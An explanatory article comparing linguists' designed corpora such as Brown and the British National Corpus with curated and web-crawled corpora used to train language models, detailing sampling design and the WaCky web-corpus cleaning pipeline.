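# Web-crawled and curated text corpora for training language models: coverage, sampling control and the limits of automatic filtering

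## What are designed, curated and web-crawled corpora?

A text corpus is a collection of electronic texts that people study or process with computer programs. Linguists have built corpora since the early 1960s to study features of a language, such as how often a word occurs, which words tend to appear beside it, and how newspaper English differs from conversational English. More recently, companies and research groups have built far larger corpora to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text.

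In *Corpus and Text*, the linguist John Sinclair (2004) held that a corpus exists for the study of language. He excluded archives and the World Wide Web, noting that the web's dimensions are unknown and constantly changing, and that it was not designed from a linguistic point of view. By that standard, hardly any of the text that trains language models today would qualify. Machine-learning researchers call any large body of training text a corpus, and this broader usage has become the usual one. Studying language and training models once seemed closer purposes. In April 1991, the planners of the British National Corpus (BNC), a 100-million-word collection of British English, listed artificial intelligence among its likely uses, alongside dictionaries and language teaching, according to the *BNC User Reference Guide*.

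Both groups measure their collections in tokens. To a linguist, a token is roughly a running word, while a language model's tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed inventory. Even within one corpus, the total depends on the counting rule. The BNC holds 96,986,707 words counted as they are printed, but 98,363,783 counted as the units marked by its grammatical tagging program, which splits forms such as "don't" in two. Comparisons between a linguist's words and a model's tokens are therefore approximate, but the collections differ so much in size that this hardly matters.

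Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. It uses most of the training text. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, reports that recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens.

Developers judge the result with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method. To compare two corpora, researchers usually train one model on each, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. The comparison fails if the test questions have ended up in the training text, which happens easily. Held warns that the part of a dataset labelled as training data may contain the test set of an existing benchmark.

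A register is a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as conversation, news report or fiction. Registers differ in vocabulary and grammar, so the mix of registers in a corpus affects every count a linguist takes from it. Sinclair described an early corpus he helped to build, which contained a large share of literary fiction because a sponsor thought users would find "good writing" reassuring. When the team wrote a grammar for learners of English, verbs that novelists use to introduce speech, such as "wail", "bark" and "grin", were far too prominent. The team could roughly correct for this only because it had documented what went into the corpus and why.

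### Three meanings of "curated"

Writers on language models use the word "curated" for different kinds of collection. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "curation" for the cleaning that turns raw data into plain-text documents, but also calls Wikipedia and books "curated sources". *DataOrchestra* (2026) uses "curation" in its title for work on individual pretraining examples. The title of a 2023 paper it cites, on a dataset of filtered web pages called RefinedWeb, contrasts "curated corpora" with "web data only". A filtered crawl is therefore curated if the word refers to cleaning, but not as the RefinedWeb title uses it. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to the proportions of different data used in training. In its everyday sense, the word fits the corpora that linguists design as well. Using the separate names "designed",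 "curated" and "web-crawled" avoids this confusion.

**A designed corpus** is a collection whose builders set its text categories, and the target share of each, before collecting any text. The earliest well-known example is the Brown Corpus, made up of American English texts printed in 1961. The *Brown Corpus Manual* (Francis and Kucera, 1964) describes how the project first set the number of samples for each category, from press reports to science fiction, and then drew samples at random within each category. The British National Corpus (BNC) also had target percentages for subject and medium.

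**A curated source** is a body of text that people choose as a whole because they know where it comes from, such as an encyclopedia, a library's books or a court archive. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) presents one such source, 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library totaling 242 billion tokens. Builders often combine several. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) brings together eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books and encyclopedias. People can choose a source without setting quotas inside it. Harvard's scanned collection spans more than 250 languages because the library held books in them, and nobody decided beforehand how many Latin volumes the dataset should have.

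**A web-crawled corpus** is built from pages saved by a program that follows links across the web. Most open training corpora start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2007 and lets anyone use them. Builders then extract the text and discard most of it, a process that machine-learning papers usually call "data curation". For example, *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) uses the term for extracting text from a page's HTML code and filtering the documents. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues) reports that the model-based filtering behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two English datasets derived from Common Crawl, removes 90% of the data, and *Recycling the Web* (2025) puts losses at up to 99% in some cases. People write the filtering rules or pick the examples that train the filter, but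 they do not pick the pages.

### Three points of control

A builder can control the contents of a corpus before collection, after collection, and at training time.

Before collection, the builder decides what may enter the corpus. Designed corpora rely almost entirely on this stage, which lets the builder gather language that nobody has yet written down. Later stages, such as filtering a crawl, cannot do this. According to the British National Corpus's *What is the BNC?*, volunteers of different ages, regions and social classes recorded their own conversations, which the project then transcribed.

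Curated sources also depend on a decision before collection, but a coarser one, since people accept or reject each source as a whole. Crawls allow a weak version of the same control. The WaCky project built web corpora for linguists, and its *Corpora* page states that the crawl for its English corpus, ukWaC, stayed within the .uk domain and used medium-frequency words from the BNC as starting points. These choices tilted the corpus towards British pages and ordinary vocabulary but did not fix the share of any register.

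A builder's main control over a web-crawled corpus is deciding what to remove after collection. Programs delete duplicates, menus, spam and pages that score badly on a quality measure. Even the routine part of this work can remove a lot of text. Marin, an open-source project to train language models, started with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets, many of which other groups had already filtered. Held reports that removing duplicates across the whole collection cut another 2.13 trillion tokens, and that removing documents containing benchmark answers cut 13.66 billion.

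Automatic filters and corpus designers select texts by different kinds of criteria. Sinclair distinguished external criteria, which concern a text's function in the community that produced it, from internal criteria, which concern the language of the text itself. He argued that corpus builders should use only external criteria, because if they choose texts for their vocabulary and then study that vocabulary, they will find what they put in. A filter whose only input is the words of a web page must use internal criteria. This is a serious defect for a linguist, but Sinclair's objection has less force for the developer of a language model, who is not trying to measure English and can judge a filter by whether it improves the model. However, the developer cannot then claim that the remaining text represents the language, or even the web.

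Builders set mixture weights, which determine how often a model trains on each kind of text. A model can train on a small, valuable collection many times and on only part of a large, mediocre one, so a source's share of training need not match its share of the stored data. Builders who use curated sources rely heavily on these weights because the sizes of their sources were not chosen with training in mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the usual practice of giving more weight to Wikipedia, books and similar sources. Developers now also weight different kinds of filtered web text. Marin's pipeline sorts every document into 200 groups by topic and quality, then uses small training runs to estimate how much to sample from each.

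This third control has no direct equivalent in a designed corpus as linguists use the term, where the proportions are fixed in the collection itself. It is also limited because a higher weight on a scarce register repeats the same texts more often in training without adding new ones.

### From one million words to 17 trillion tokens

The Brown Corpus contains 1,014,312 words and was considered large, but linguists wanted more text. About half of the different word forms in Brown occur only once, and Sinclair estimated that a lexicographer needs at least 20 instances of a word for even an outline description. He also estimated that if two words each occur 20 times in a million words, finding them together 20 times would take a corpus of about 20 million words, and a phrase of three such words would take about 200 million. Brown is too small for studying such pairs or three-word phrases, the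 BNC is large enough for the pairs, and ukWaC is large enough for both.

Corpora built to train language models are much larger. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Liang's Atlantic-CC reached 17.1 trillion tokens in December 2026, using small models trained to imitate a larger model's filtering decisions.

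| Collection | Date | Size | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1964 | 1.01 million words | designed | Francis and Kucera |
| British National Corpus | completed 1994 | 98.4 million words | designed | British National Corpus |
| ukWaC | late 2000s | 1.9 billion tokens | web-crawled | WaCky, which rounds it to 2 billion words |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 2025 | 242 billion tokens | curated source | Zittrain |
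| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | web-crawled | Penedo and colleagues |
| Atlantic-CC | December 2026 | 17.1 trillion tokens | web-crawled | Liang |

Atlantic-CC is about 9,000 times the size of ukWaC and some 170,000 times the size of the BNC.

According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's archive holds 2.20 billion web pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. This is roughly 190 kilobytes a page, far more than the words on a typical page take up, because most of what a crawler saves is code for layout and scripts. About 768 million of the pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited before, so most of the archive came from addresses it had already visited.

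Labour is the first reason that quotas cannot be filled by hand at this scale. Work on the BNC took from 1991 to 1994 and produced 4,049 texts. Library science students in Leeds picked about half of the book titles from a printed catalogue and noted the author, title and price of each. Publishers in the project then had to supply electronic copies, some of which they made by scanning, according to *Encoding the British National Corpus*. At that pace, a corpus the size of Atlantic-CC would take about half a million years. Sorting existing documents by hand would be quicker but still impractical. Marin's pipeline began with 18.71 billion documents, and one person spending ten seconds on each, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 26,000 years. By comparison, the November crawl captured an average of 1,800 pages a second for two weeks.

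The second reason is limited supply, which more staff would not fix. The BNC's design called for 60% of its written titles to come from books. Sixty per cent of Atlantic-CC would be more than 10 trillion tokens, over 40 times the size of Harvard's entire public-domain release. Speech is even scarcer. The BNC's planners thought that a general corpus should ideally contain a high proportion of spoken language, but settled for about 10% because recording and transcription cost so much. The same share of Atlantic-CC would be 1.7 trillion tokens of transcribed speech.

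Quotas are also harder to fill from the web. The Brown team could draw at random from library holdings, and the BNC team from a catalogue of books in print. The web has no such catalogue, and most pages carry no reliable label for their register, so a person or a program has to identify the personal letters or court judgments in a crawl before anyone can fill a quota for them.

People still make choices by hand at this scale, but about whole sources or datasets, whereas the BNC's builders judged individual texts. *The Common Pile* draws on 30 sources, which yielded enough text to train models on one and two trillion tokens, well short of the 15 to 40 trillion that Held gives for recent models. Marin's team catalogued 152 datasets with their licences and origins, and used programs to sort the documents inside them.

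## How does a designed corpus control what goes in?

The builders of a designed corpus choose texts much as opinion pollsters choose people. They first define a population, the whole body of language the corpus should represent. They then look for a sampling frame, an itemised list of that population, because they cannot sample fairly from a set whose members are unknown. The population for the Brown Corpus was edited English prose printed in the United States during 1961. For most categories, the frame was the holdings of the Brown University Library and the Providence Athenaeum, both in Providence, Rhode Island.

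A sampling frame rarely matches its population exactly. A book from 1961 that neither library had acquired could not enter the Brown Corpus. Where they had to go beyond the two libraries, Francis and Kucera drew daily newspapers from the list of titles that the New York Public Library kept on microfilm, and took some hobby and popular magazines from one of the largest second-hand magazine shops in New York City. They admitted that such decisions about ephemeral material were rather arbitrary.

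The Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus (LOB) is Brown's British counterpart, with 500 texts of about 2,000 words, also from 1961. Its team used published bibliographies as sampling frames, and Johansson, Leech and Goodluck (1978), in *Manual of Information to accompany the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus of British English*, describe how badly these could fit. The index of British books covered 1960 to 1964, so the team discarded about 70% of the titles it drew because they did not date from 1961. The press guide for magazines fit even less well. It included titles that had ceased publication, and its subject index listed some magazines under four or five headings and others under only one, so a plain random draw would have given some magazines up to five times the chance of others. The team counted each title once when it drew from several headings, and relied mainly on the broadest headings, which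 tilted the sample towards major periodicals.

### Random draws and fixed quotas

The simplest way to use a sampling frame is simple random sampling. The builder numbers every item and picks with a table of random numbers, so each item has the same chance of being chosen.

This method handles rare registers badly. Suppose a register makes up 0.2% of the texts in a population and a team draws 500 texts, as many as Brown and LOB each contain. On average the team would get one text from that register, but the chance of getting none is 0.998 to the power of 500, or about 37%, and the chance of getting two or more is about 26%. To reduce the chance of getting none to below 1%, the team would have to draw about 2,300 texts.

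Stratified random sampling, the method behind Brown, removes the risk of missing a small category by chance, because the builders fix the number of texts for each category, or stratum, before they draw any. Brown has one sample from a college catalogue among its 500 (0.2%) because the design reserved a place for it. Stratification also steadies the size of larger categories. Brown has nine samples of humour by design, while a simple random draw of 500 from a population with the same 1.8% share of humour would usually produce between three and fifteen.

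However, someone has to choose the strata and their sizes, because random selection can't determine them. Six people met at Brown University in February 1963, drew up a list of categories, and independently proposed how many samples each category should have. Francis and Kucera averaged the answers and adjusted a few of them later. Only the finer subdivisions followed the amounts that publishers had printed in 1961. The result was 374 samples of informative prose, including 80 of learned writing and 44 of press reportage, and 126 of imaginative prose, including 6 of science fiction. The design excluded verse, drama, and fiction samples that were more than half dialogue.

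The LOB team copied these numbers almost exactly, then added its own weights. Britain had a divide between national and regional newspapers that America lacked, so the team gave national titles 60% of the places in reportage and editorials, citing their circulation and influence. It also deliberately included one or two influential magazines. The team found that the boundaries between categories were unclear. Brown's compilers had filed some biographies under popular lore, for example. Johansson and colleagues advise anyone comparing the two corpora to merge hobbies, popular lore and belles lettres into one category, which makes up almost a third of each corpus.

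LOB's compilers conceded that the corpus is not "representative in a strict statistical sense". In their view, a million words drawn at random from a year's printing would not be ideal either, because how widely a text circulates and who reads it also matter. Random selection within the categories served only to keep the compilers' personal tastes out of the choice of individual texts.

### Should a corpus mirror actual use?

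In *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993), the linguist Douglas Biber argued that corpus builders should not set quotas in proportion to how common each register is, even if they knew those proportions.

Biber started from the problem that nobody knows how many texts of each register a country produces. A census does show how many people of each age, sex and class live there, so a proportional corpus would have to sample people and collect the language they use. He estimated that about 90% of the texts in such a corpus would be conversations. It would yield good averages for the language as a whole, but linguists seldom want those, and it is already known that most language use is conversation. The other 10% contains most kinds of register and most of the variation between them. Biber added that books, newspapers and news broadcasts have far more influence than their frequency suggests.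 He concluded that a corpus is representative if it includes the full range of linguistic variation in a language, whatever the proportions.

The argument is strong for a small corpus. A one-million-word corpus sampled proportionally would have about 100,000 words for everything except conversation. That is enough for 50 samples of the size used in Brown, and if they were spread over fifteen categories as in Brown, science fiction would get less than one sample.

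The mix of registers in a corpus affects what a word's overall frequency means. Suppose a word occurs 100 times per million words in conversation and 10 times per million everywhere else. Its overall frequency would be 91 per million in a corpus that was 90% conversation, but about 14 per million in one with the British National Corpus's share of everyday conversation, 4.3%. Both corpora would show the same contrast between conversation and other registers, which is the kind of finding Biber cared about. But only the first would give an estimate of how often people actually meet the word.

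Tamás Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, agreed that builders cannot make a proportional sample of text types. For the Brown corpus to be proportional in its humour, someone would have had to establish that humour made up 1.8% of everything written in the United States in the year it covered, and with that knowledge there would be little need for the sample. But Váradi rejected Biber's alternative because it appealed to the importance of registers in a culture without offering any way to measure it, which let subjective judgement into data that linguists present as solid evidence. To Váradi, careful random selection within the categories was then like looking for a lost key where the light is good. He also objected to giving the word "representative" a new meaning when statisticians and the public already share a clear one.

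Váradi is right about the measurement. Biber's argument is a good reason to include rare registers and to give them more than their natural share, but it does not determine the size of any quota. Whether fiction should make up 10% or 25% of a corpus is a judgement about what matters, and two careful teams could disagree without either making a detectable mistake. Lancaster University's textbook unit *Representativeness, balance and sampling* describes any claim of balance as "largely an act of faith rather than a statement of fact". It notes that corpus builders often adopt an existing design and assume that their own corpus will therefore be balanced, as the makers of the American, Korean and Polish national corpora did with the British one.

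The builders' judgement about the mix does less harm when they label their categories and publish the sizes. Users can then study each register separately, or reweight the counts using their own estimate of how common each register is, much as developers of language models reset the mixture of text in training. Biber's worry about crowding out also matters less as corpora grow, because a tenth of a one-billion-word corpus is 100 million words, as much as the whole British National Corpus.

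Some linguists concluded that size made quotas unnecessary. Sinclair proposed a "monitor corpus" that would keep growing, with a program comparing new text against the existing stock and keeping only what differed. This assumes that a corpus balances itself once it is big enough, which the Lancaster textbook calls arguably unwarranted. Váradi reports an oral tradition that Randolph Quirk and Geoffrey Leech once defended balanced corpora against Sinclair's side in a debate at Oxford, and that the audience preferred Sinclair.

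### Targets and results in the British National Corpus

The planners of the BNC wanted it to reflect both what people write and what people read, but no single list covered either. Catalogues of new books include many that hardly anyone reads, and sales are so uneven that sampling in proportion to them would have produced a very narrow selection. The planners therefore combined several sources and set targets for three features of written texts.

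- **Domain** is the subject field. Imaginative writing was to supply 25% and informative writing 75%, divided among eight subjects such as social science, leisure and world affairs.
- **Medium** is the form of publication. Books were to supply 60%, periodicals 30%, and everything else, from leaflets to letters and scripts, the remaining 10%.
- **Time** is the date of publication. Informative texts had to date from 1975 or later, but imaginative ones could go back to 1960 because people go on reading them for longer.

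The planners set the target for each feature independently. They did not, for example, try to make 25% of the periodicals imaginative. Nine domains and five media make 45 combinations, and with independent targets the team did not have to fill each one. But these targets did not control how domains and media were combined. Fiction in book form could have made up anything from none of the written corpus to 25% of it, with the targets for both domain and medium still met.

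The randomly chosen half of the books came from *Whitaker's Books in Print* for 1992. The team drew them without regard to domain or time and classified them afterwards. This half served as a control group for checking the categories that guided the rest of the selection. According to the British National Corpus reference guide, the draw was limited to titles that came from a British publisher, consisted mainly of text, ran to a worthwhile length and cost less than a set price.

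For the other half of the books, the team worked through bestseller lists, literary prizes and records of the most-borrowed library books. These sources produced mostly fiction, so the team took no more than 120,000 words from any one author, equal to three samples of the standard 40,000 words, and rejected books in any category that was already full. When some domains looked likely to fall short, it made an extra selection from the short-loan collections of seven university libraries, which hold books students need for their courses.

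The table compares the main targets with the reference guide's word counts. The speech row is a share of the whole corpus, and the other rows are shares of the written part.

| Category | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginative writing | 25% | 18.75% |
| Informative writing | 75% | 81.2% |
| Books | 60% | 57.2% |
| Periodicals | 30% | 32.5% |
| Other written media | 10% | 10.3% |
| Speech | about 10% | 10.6% |

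In the BNC, each medium's share came within three percentage points of its target, but imaginative writing fell short by a quarter. The size of the shortfall depends on the unit of counting. The 476 imaginative texts make up 15% of the written texts, 18.75% of the words and 27% of the sentences. Their share of sentences is higher than their share of words because their sentences average about 12 words, compared with about 20 in the informative texts. The planners set the target as a share of samples, the measure by which the corpus fell furthest short.

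The British National Corpus's own documents differ on its targets. *Creating the BNC* gives periodicals a target of 25%, but their actual share was 32.5%. It also states that the eight informative subjects were to supply roughly equal amounts, but in the finished corpus world affairs has 19.6% of the written words and belief and thought has 3.45%. The reference guide instead describes subject targets that the project settled "by consensus", based loosely on about 20 years of British book publishing.

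The planners set fiction at 25%, knowing that this was more than its share of publishing. Catalogues suggested that imaginative texts accounted for significantly less, and counting unpublished reports and correspondence would have reduced the share further. The planners raised the figure to reflect "the influential cultural role of literature and creative writing". This applies Biber's appeal to importance and has the weakness that Váradi identified. Cultural influence is a reason for raising the figure, but it does not explain why the planners chose 25% rather than 20% or 35%.

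Cost limited speech to about 10% of the BNC, although the planners regarded conversation as the dominant form of language. The difficulty of transcription had kept every earlier spoken corpus below about one million words. For the BNC, 124 adults recorded their conversations for up to a week. The project aimed to recruit equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each of six age groups and four social classes. Recruiting 1,000 people would have given a sounder sample, but would have meant transcribing 50 to 100 million words. Together with recordings from a separate project on teenagers, the volunteers' tapes yielded 4.2 million words. Despite the equal recruitment targets, recordings by women supplied 58% of the words, and the highest social class supplied about twice as many as the lowest.

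Sampling speakers in this way would have missed speech that few people produce but many hear, such as lectures, trials and broadcast interviews. The planners added 6.2 million words from four kinds of setting: education, business, public life and leisure. They planned equal shares of each, with 60% dialogue and 40% monologue in every setting. In the finished corpus, the shares ranged from 21% for business to 27% for public life.

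### What the design could not control

Some copyright holders refused permission or never replied, so the team had to drop or replace texts it had already selected. If some kinds of publisher refused more often than others, even the randomly chosen half of the books was no longer a random sample.

The team recorded information about authors only where it was easy to find, for example on a book's dust jacket, so much of it is missing. The author's age is unknown for 75% of the written words, the place of residence for 65% and the sex for 41%. The corpus is therefore a poor basis for comparing younger and older writers, even though it probably contains many of both. The planners had no statistics on which to base a quota for unpublished writing, so they relied on what the reference guide calls "intuitive estimates".

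The design also fixed the corpus in time, and nobody has added a text since 1994. Versatile's *British National Corpus* notes that "website" does not occur in the corpus and "web site" occurs once. "Email" appears 34 times, as often as "Luddite". Kilgarriff, Atkins and Rundell (2007) described the BNC as a pre-Web design, and noted that by then people could build a 100-million-word corpus to order in a few weeks.

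### The 2014 successor

A team at Lancaster University built a new British National Corpus two decades after the original. The new corpus kept the original's stratified sampling and its size of about 90 million written words and 10 million spoken ones (Brezina, Hawtin and McEnery, 2021, *The Written British National Corpus 2014*).

The main change was that the new team based the strata on genre, such as academic prose or newspaper reports, from the start. The original planners had set targets for domain and medium but not for genre. In 2001 the linguist David Lee sorted the finished corpus into genres, 46 of them in the written part, and many had too little text to study.

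| Genre | 1994 corpus | 2014 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Academic prose | 16.5% | 20% |
| Fiction | 16.6% | 20% |
| Newspapers | 9.6% | 20% |
| Magazines | 7.6% | 20% |
| Online and electronic language | 0.2% | 5% |
| Other writing | 39.5% | 5% |
| Speech | 10% | 10% |

Four equal shares of 20% make the genres easy to compare, but they do not reflect how much of each the British read or write. The team also corrected some imbalances within the original's genres. Tabloid newspapers made up only 0.7% of the 1994 corpus, while the new one has equal amounts from serious, mass-market and regional papers. The team dropped some categories, including personal letters. When matching the old corpus conflicted with representing present-day English well, the team chose present-day English, reasoning that users who wanted a closer match could leave out the electronic texts.

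Brezina and colleagues follow Biber in not sampling electronic language in proportion to its volume, because the most common kinds of message would have crowded out the rest. They divided it into tweets, Facebook posts, blog posts, forums, emails, text messages and online reviews, and then divided some of these again. Giving travel blogs their own category guaranteed that the corpus would include some, which a single category for all blogs would have left to chance.

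The British National Corpus 2014 team began with a small budget and no publishers as partners, but money and permissions were less of an obstacle than in the early 1990s. UK copyright law now has exceptions for non-commercial research and text mining, and many academic publications carry licences that allow reuse. Some publishers later agreed to supply texts, partly because the team could argue that it was entitled to collect them anyway. According to Lancaster University's *The British National Corpus 2014*, the whole corpus is now available for non-commercial research.

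The team still had to improvise somewhat to define the population. It wanted British English from around 2014 and accepted texts from 2010 to 2019. It checked novelists' profiles to confirm that they were native speakers of British English. For academic prose, it accepted authors with a post at a British university, although researchers from any country can hold such posts. For anonymous online reviews, it relied on the .uk web domain, as WaCky did for its whole English crawl.

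About 60% of the corpus is a stratified random sample. For newspapers, the team could list every date in the period and draw from that list, and for books and journals it had fairly complete catalogues. It had no such list for tweets, forums or blogs, so it collected those texts from sources it chose by hand and checked the results for seven known kinds of bias, including a preference for whatever is easiest to obtain.

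## How were the WaCky web corpora built, and how do they compare with designed corpora?

ukWaC, a corpus of 1.9 billion tokens of English, dates from 2007 and came out of WaCky (the "Web as Corpus kool ynitiative"), an informal group of researchers who also built web corpora of French, German and Italian. Its builders took text from the web and examined afterwards what they had collected, whereas the BNC's builders set their targets first and then looked for texts to fill them.

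Ferraresi, Zanchetta and colleagues (2008) explain in *Introducing and evaluating ukWaC, a very large web-derived corpus of English* that they wanted a general-purpose corpus as varied as the BNC, one that represented English in general rather than the web. They hoped to include sermons, recipes, technical manuals, short stories and, ideally, transcripts of speech, as well as blogs and forum posts. But they set no quotas for these, and they influenced the mix mainly by choosing where the crawl began.

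### Choosing where the crawl begins

A crawler starts from a list of web addresses, called seeds, and follows the links on those pages. The WaCky team got its seeds by sending Google 2,000 random pairs of words and collecting up to ten results for each pair. Pairs had worked best in trials. Single words tended to bring up dictionary definitions, and longer combinations often brought up pages that were only lists of words.

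Baroni and Kilgarriff, in *Large linguistically-processed Web corpora for multiple languages*, argued that commercial search engines give linguists poor access to the web, and that crawling it directly lets them remove duplicates and tag the text for grammar. Pomikálek, Rychlý and Kilgarriff note in *Scaling to Billion-plus Word Corpora* that Google returned at most 1,000 hits for a query, could not search by word class, and could change its methods without telling anyone.

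The source of the seed words affects the kind of page retrieved. Ueyama tested this on three Japanese corpora in *Evaluation of Web-based Corpora*. Ferraresi and colleagues concluded from that work that words from newspapers and reference corpora tend to retrieve academic and journalistic pages about public affairs, while words from a basic vocabulary list retrieve blogs and bulletin boards.

To get both kinds of page, the WaCky team made 1,000 word pairs from mid-frequency BNC words, 500 from the spoken part of the BNC, and 500 from a vocabulary list for foreign learners of English. The learners' list contained rather formal words, so it may have brought in few personal pages. This mixture is the closest thing ukWaC has to a quota, but nobody could tell in advance how many pages of each kind it would yield.

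Two thousand pairs could give up to 20,000 addresses. The team deleted repeats and kept one random address for each domain name, which left 6,528. It gave these to the crawler in random order, restricted the crawl to the .uk domain, and stopped it after ten days. The restriction kept ukWaC comparable with the BNC and spared the team from deciding which English-speaking countries to include, but it did not guarantee British English, since anyone can write for a .uk site.

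Keeping one address per domain spread out the starting points, but a crawl can still take most of its pages from the sites where it started. WaCky's crawler, Heritrix, works roughly breadth-first, downloading the seeds, then the pages they link to, and so on. It also tends to finish one site before moving to the next. Biemann, Bildhauer and colleagues report in *Scalable Construction of High-Quality Web Corpora* that the sites on the seed list supplied 84% of the documents in deWaC, WaCky's German corpus. If ukWaC had a similar share, each of its 6,528 starting sites supplied about 350 documents on average, and the Google results largely determined which sites the corpus drew on.

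Biemann and colleagues add that breadth-first crawling favours pages that many others link to, and that nobody can correct this bias afterwards. A crawler that follows one random link at a time has biases that researchers can correct, but it collects far less text in the same time, and no project had yet built a web corpus that way.

### From web page to running text

The team kept only HTML pages between 5 and 200 kilobytes. Very small pages contain little text once the HTML code is removed, and very large ones tend to be lists, such as library indexes and store catalogues. The team excluded PDF and Word files because it knew of no reliable tool for converting them, although it granted that they might contain interesting language.

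The team then deleted every copy of any page that had exact duplicates, including the first. It had looked at about fifty such pages and found mostly warning messages, copyright statements and similar text.

The remaining pages still contained boilerplate, the text that repeats across many pages, such as menus, disclaimers and footers. Boilerplate distorts word counts and clutters the examples that a linguist reads. It is hard to remove because a menu consists of ordinary words, and nothing in the code reliably labels it as a menu. However, menus need a lot of code for links and formatting, while a paragraph of prose needs very little. The WaCky team therefore kept, from each page, the single unbroken stretch with the highest value of

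*number of tokens − number of tags*

where a tag is one instruction in the HTML code, such as the start of a link or the end of a paragraph. An invented recipe page shows how this works.

| Part of the page, in order | Words | Tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Introduction | 90 | 4 | +86 |
| Advertisement | 12 | 42 | −30 |
| Cooking method | 150 | 10 | +140 |
| Copyright notice | 25 | 2 | +23 |
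| Footer links | 8 | 24 | −16 |

The highest-scoring stretch runs from the introduction to the copyright notice, with a total of 86 − 30 + 140 + 23 = 219. The rule correctly cuts the menu and the footer links, each of which would lower the total. But it keeps the copyright notice, which is boilerplate written as plain prose. It also keeps the advertisement, because the stretch must be continuous.

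If the advertisement had 120 tags, its score would be −108. The stretch from the introduction to the copyright notice would score only 141, while the cooking method and the copyright notice alone would score 163, so the rule would drop both the introduction and the advertisement. The rule can also cut lists at the edges of a page. If the recipe ended with twelve ingredients of three words and four tags each, that list would score −12 and be cut. Ferraresi and colleagues acknowledged both kinds of error, in the middle of a page and at its margins.

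Even so, the rule scored 85.41 on the test pages of CLEANEVAL, a 2007 competition for cleaning web text, against 84.07 for the best competitor. It needed no training examples.

The team then applied two vocabulary tests. The first used a list of 151 function words, such as "the", "of" and "and". A page had to contain at least ten different function words and at least thirty in total, and these had to make up at least a quarter of its words. Ordinary English prose passes easily, but a catalogue page with 400 words of product names and only 20 function words fails. A page in French also fails, so the test served as a simple language check too.

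The second test targeted pornographic sites, which often contained long machine-generated texts, probably meant to attract search engines. The team listed words that were very frequent in trial crawls of such sites and discarded any page that contained at least three different words from the list or at least ten occurrences in total. These limits did not depend on a page's length, so a long, harmless document could reach them more easily than a short one.

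### Removing near-duplicates

A near-duplicate is a document that shares much of its text with another in the same corpus. Duplicates are a particular problem for linguists because much of their work is finding words that occur together unusually often, and a text copied fifty times makes its phrases seem common in the language.

The team removed boilerplate before looking for near-duplicates. Otherwise, a shared menu could make different articles from one site look like duplicates, and the same article on two sites could be missed as a duplicate because the menus differed.

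For each document, a program removed the function words and took a random sample of 25 different sequences of five words. If two documents shared at least two of these sequences, the program discarded the later one. Two matches were good evidence of duplication because unrelated texts very rarely share even one run of five content words. The team checked twenty pairs that shared exactly two sequences, and all twenty overlapped substantially.

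The program discarded the later document of every matching pair, even when the earlier one had also been discarded. If A matched B, B matched C, and C matched D, only A stayed in the corpus, although D might have had nothing in common with A.

The method misses some partial copies. If a 200-word notice reappears inside a 5,000-word page, the two documents share only about 4% of their combined word sequences, so on average one of the 25 samples would match, and the rule requires two. Pomikálek and colleagues later found 28,716 documents in ukWaC, about 1% of the total, made up entirely of text that also appears elsewhere in the corpus. In 85,693 documents, about 3%, at least 80% of the text was duplicated.

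For their Big Web Corpus (BiWeC), Pomikálek and colleagues dropped the sampling. Their program sorted every ten-word sequence in the corpus, listed those that occurred more than once, and calculated how much of each document they covered. Removing documents that were more than half duplicate text cut BiWeC from 9 billion tokens to 5.5 billion. The builder chooses this threshold, and a stricter one gives a cleaner but smaller corpus.

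The unit compared when removing duplicates also matters. According to WaCky, a later version of its German corpus with duplicate sentences and some other noise removed has 0.88 billion words, about half of the original 1.7 billion. But removing duplicate sentences also removes real repetition, because people write some short sentences, such as "Hello!" or "Thank you", again and again. COW, another family of web corpora, also keeps one copy of each sentence in its public versions, but records how often the sentence occurred so that users can restore the true counts.

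### How much survived

| Stage | Data | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 351 GB | not reported |
| After filtering and cleaning | 19 GB | 5.69 million |
| After near-duplicate removal | 12 GB | 2.69 million |

The finished corpus is 3.4% of the size of the raw crawl, but the team discarded much less language than this suggests, because the raw pages included HTML code and scripts. The near-duplicate step gives a fairer comparison because the data was plain text both before and after it. This step removed 53% of the documents but only 37% of the data, so the documents it removed were on average about half as long as those it kept.

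Ferraresi and colleagues chose precision (the share of kept text that is good) over recall (the share of good text that is kept). They reasoned that the web is so large that losing some good pages hardly matters.

Discarding pages is reasonable if they resemble the ones that remain, because a longer crawl will replace them. It is harder to justify when a rule removes a particular kind of writing. Another ten days of crawling would not add reports published only as PDFs, or pages with fewer than thirty function words, because the same rules would remove them again.

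On a single server, the crawl took ten days, near-duplicate removal four, and grammatical tagging five, whereas the BNC took about three years to build. But the team had "limited control" over the contents with this faster method, and they concluded that builders of such corpora have to investigate the composition afterwards.

### Coverage and enrichment

*The WaCky Wide Web* (Baroni, Bernardini and colleagues, 2009) compares the vocabulary of ukWaC with that of the BNC, a designed corpus, using two measures of overlap. It counts a word as well attested if it occurs at least 20 times, the minimum that Sinclair suggested for a dictionary entry.

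*coverage = words well attested in both corpora ÷ words well attested in the BNC*

*enrichment = words well attested only in ukWaC ÷ words well attested in ukWaC*

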